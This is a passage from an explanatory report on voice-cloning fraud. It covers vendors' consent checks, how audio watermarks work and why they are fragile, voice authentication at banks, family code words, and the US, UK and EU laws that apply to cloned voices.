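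In his testimony, Brookman credits both Resemble AI and Descript with making misuse more difficult, but the researchers also got past Resemble AI's check, so only Descript's was somewhat effective. Identity checks were also weak, as Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address. Consumer Reports recommended that services also collect credit card details, so that investigators could trace a fraudulent recording to a customer.

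ElevenLabs disputed the impression that it did little, telling Consumer Reports that it screened customers and blocked clones of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. *Safety*, the company's current account of its safeguards, still includes the block on celebrities and other high-risk voices, and adds that software and human reviewers look for abuse. The block would make it harder to repeat the Biden robocall, which Brookman says was made with ElevenLabs, but it does not protect private people whose voices might be cloned to call their relatives.

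ElevenLabs applies its strictest rule to only one of its two cloning tools. ElevenLabs' *Voice Cloning* says that customers may make a "professional" clone only of their own voice, even if someone else consents, and the company verifies this with software. The professional tool works best with 30 minutes to three hours of audio. The "instant" tool needs only one or two minutes, and the safety page mentions no such verification for it. A scammer with a short clip would choose the instant tool anyway. In November 2026, a plan that included the instant tool cost $6 a month, according to a buyer's guide by the software company Fora Soft (2026).

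A recorded consent statement is a better check, but it becomes easier to fake as free models improve. OpenAI requires the speaker to read a fixed sentence, which is set for each language. It rejects the consent recording if it departs from the script, and the voice sample if it does not match the consent recording. An impostor could make the consent recording with another company's clone or a free model, and the two recordings would match because both imitate the same person. The matching software would then have to detect that the voice was artificial, and the ASVspoof 5 results showed that speaker verification often accepts clones.

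*Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, proposes a stricter version for open models. A language model writes a new sentence for each session, such as one that gives consent and then mentions the weather. The speaker reads it into a microphone, and speech recognition software checks the words before the cloning model starts. This prevents an impostor from reusing an old recording. Hugging Face admits that someone could generate the sentence with another synthesiser. Anyone who runs the code on their own computer can also delete the check.

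### How a watermark works

Some developers accept that misuse will happen and mark their audio so that others can identify it later. An audio watermark is a faint signal that software adds to speech and that other software can find. In a simple version, a secret key generates a random-looking sequence of +1s and −1s, one for each sample of the waveform. The software adds a small multiple of the sequence to the speech:

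yᵢ = xᵢ + a·wᵢ

Here xᵢ is a sample of the original speech, wᵢ is the matching +1 or −1, a is the strength of the mark and yᵢ is the marked sample. A detector that has the key multiplies each sample by wᵢ and averages the results over all N samples:

D = (1/N) Σ yᵢwᵢ = a + (1/N) Σ xᵢwᵢ

The first term equals a, because wᵢ² is always 1. The second is close to zero, because the speech is unrelated to the secret sequence, and it shrinks as the recording gets longer.

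In an invented example, the speech has a typical strength of 1,000 and the mark has a strength of 10. In ten seconds of audio at 24,000 samples per second, the second term is typically about 2. D is therefore near 10 for marked speech and near 0 for unmarked speech, and a threshold of 5 misclassifies about 0.7% of clips. In one second of audio, the second term is typically about 6, and the same threshold misclassifies 22% of clips. Any watermark is harder to find in a short clip, whatever the strengths.

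This simple mark is fragile. Cutting a single sample from the start misaligns the sequence, so the detector has to search for the right position. Newer systems therefore train two neural networks together, one to hide the mark and the other to find it after simulated compression, noise and cuts.

Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning and publishes open models under the name Chatterbox, uses a watermark called PerTh. According to Resemble AI, PerTh places tones within a few hertz of the strongest peaks in the speech. Listeners don't notice them because a loud sound masks a quiet one close to it in frequency. The company claims in its notes for *Chatterbox Turbo* that its detector finds the mark with nearly 100% accuracy and that the mark survives MP3 compression and editing.

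Academic tests of watermarks have been less encouraging. In 2025, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues tested nine schemes in *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?*, and none survived every kind of distortion. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, published the same year by O'Reilly, Jin and colleagues, showed that an attacker could remove leading speech watermarks with little loss of quality, without knowing how the scheme worked.

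Watermarks have to be inaudible, which helps explain this result. A neural codec or vocoder rebuilds speech from a compact description of what listeners hear, so passing marked speech through one can remove the mark while preserving the voice.

Users of an open model can avoid the watermark without attacking it. The sample code for Resemble AI's *Chatterbox Turbo ONNX*, a version that runs on the user's own computer, generates the speech and then adds the watermark in a step marked "optional", so a user who skips that step gets unmarked speech. Resemble AI's *Chatterbox Multilingual v3* (2026) turned the watermark on by default for people who run the model themselves. This will mark the output of users who keep the default settings, but the licence allows anyone to alter the code.

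Commercial services have more control, because customers receive only the finished audio. ElevenLabs attaches a digitally signed record of origin to its files, under the C2PA industry standard, and offers a public classifier that recognises its own output. A newsroom can use the record to trace an untouched file to its source, but the record is lost when someone plays the file over a telephone line, which carries only sound. Although finding a mark proves that a service made the clip, a clip without one may be genuine speech, may have had its mark removed, or may come from a model that doesn't add marks.

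### Voice login and family code words

In March 2024 OpenAI urged banks to phase out voice authentication for account access, and *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) repeated the advice that June. The journalist Joseph Cox had already used an ElevenLabs clone of his own voice in 2023 to pass the voice check at his British bank, Lloyds. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity. There is no public count of how many have since stopped.

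A bank can replace the voiceprint with a code from an app or a call back to a registered number. These checks don't depend on how a voice sounds, so better cloning does not weaken them.

The US Federal Trade Commission advises people who get a suspicious call that seems to come from a relative to hang up and phone the relative on a number they already know. The FBI has suggested that families agree on a secret word. Calling back works even if the scammer has faked the caller ID, because a new call normally goes to the number's real owner.

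The evidence that this advice works is anecdotal. Consumer Reports collected stories from people who believed that scammers had imitated someone they knew, and several show how they discovered the deception. A woman in Minnesota heard her daughter crying, then checked a location app and saw that she was at home. A grandmother in New York got a call from a voice that sounded exactly like her grandson's but called her "Gramma". Her real grandson always calls her "Gramma Beth", so the name served as an unplanned code word.

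Other stories show how hard it is to follow the advice in the moment. A caller claiming to be a woman's grandson said he had been in a car crash and asked her not to tell his parents. A bank teller warned her that it was a scam, but she did not believe it because she was sure she had recognised the voice.

### Laws and enforcement

Fraud is illegal whether or not the voice is artificial. Newer rules target particular uses of artificial voices or give people a legal claim against someone who copies their voice.

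| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US ruling on AI voices in robocalls | Anyone who makes automated calls to people in the United States | In force since February 2024 |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | People who use someone's voice without permission, and makers of tools whose main purpose is to do so | In force since July 2024 |
| US NO FAKES Act | People who make or publish unauthorised digital copies of a person, and some makers of tools and online platforms | A bill in Congress |
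| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Developers of systems that generate audio, and organisations that publish deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |

In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that an AI voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent before they use one. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* describes the decision less exactly, as making AI voices in robocalls illegal. State attorneys general can sue offenders, and recipients can sue for $500 to $1,500 per call.

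The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the Biden robocall, $6 million in September 2024, and the phone company that carried the calls settled for $1 million. The FCC based the fine on rules against false caller ID because the calls came before its ruling on AI voices. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges over the calls in June 2025.

The case probably deters political consultants, who need a public reputation, but it is unlikely to deter a gang that calls from abroad under a false number. The effect on such gangs is hard to measure, since the FTC had no specific data on voice-cloning scams at the time of Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

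The FTC also has a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, but it does not cover someone who poses as a grandson. Consumer Reports urged the FTC to extend the ban to the impersonation of individuals and to hold companies responsible when they knowingly facilitate fraud (*Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General*, 2025). It also argues in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that services with minimal safeguards may already be breaking consumer protection law.

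The FTC had made a similar argument against Rytr, a company whose software could write unlimited fake product reviews. Brookman cited that case to the Senate as an example of action against a risky tool. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, which suggests it has become less willing to hold toolmakers responsible for what their customers do.

State laws mostly let people sue. Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act to protect performers, although it covers everyone's voice. The act applies to tools whose main purpose is unauthorised copying, and a general cloning service can argue that it has a different purpose. Older laws can also apply to these companies. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York relied on the state's existing privacy and consumer protection laws to let two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, continue part of a lawsuit accusing Lovo of cloning their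 voices without permission. Such lawsuits are more useful to performers who have a lawyer and know who copied their voice than to parents who were tricked into wiring money to an unknown caller.

The NO FAKES Act would create a national right over digital copies of a person's voice and appearance, and would require online platforms to remove unauthorised copies on request. According to Fora Soft's guide, the bill was advancing in Congress in November 2026. Britain has no equivalent right. *When AI steals your voice, UK law is silent* (2026), by the law firm CMS, explains that people there rely on a patchwork of copyright, data protection, trademark law and "passing off", the law against trading on someone else's reputation.

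Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic or satirical. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add the mark. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

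Unlike many others in the Act, these duties also apply to open models. The developer must supply the mark, but users can still remove it afterwards, and the Act exempts people who use a system for purely personal purposes. Few enforcement results can exist so soon after the deadlines. The rules have already influenced at least one developer, because Resemble AI cited Article 50 in June 2026 when explaining why its new open model marks speech by default.
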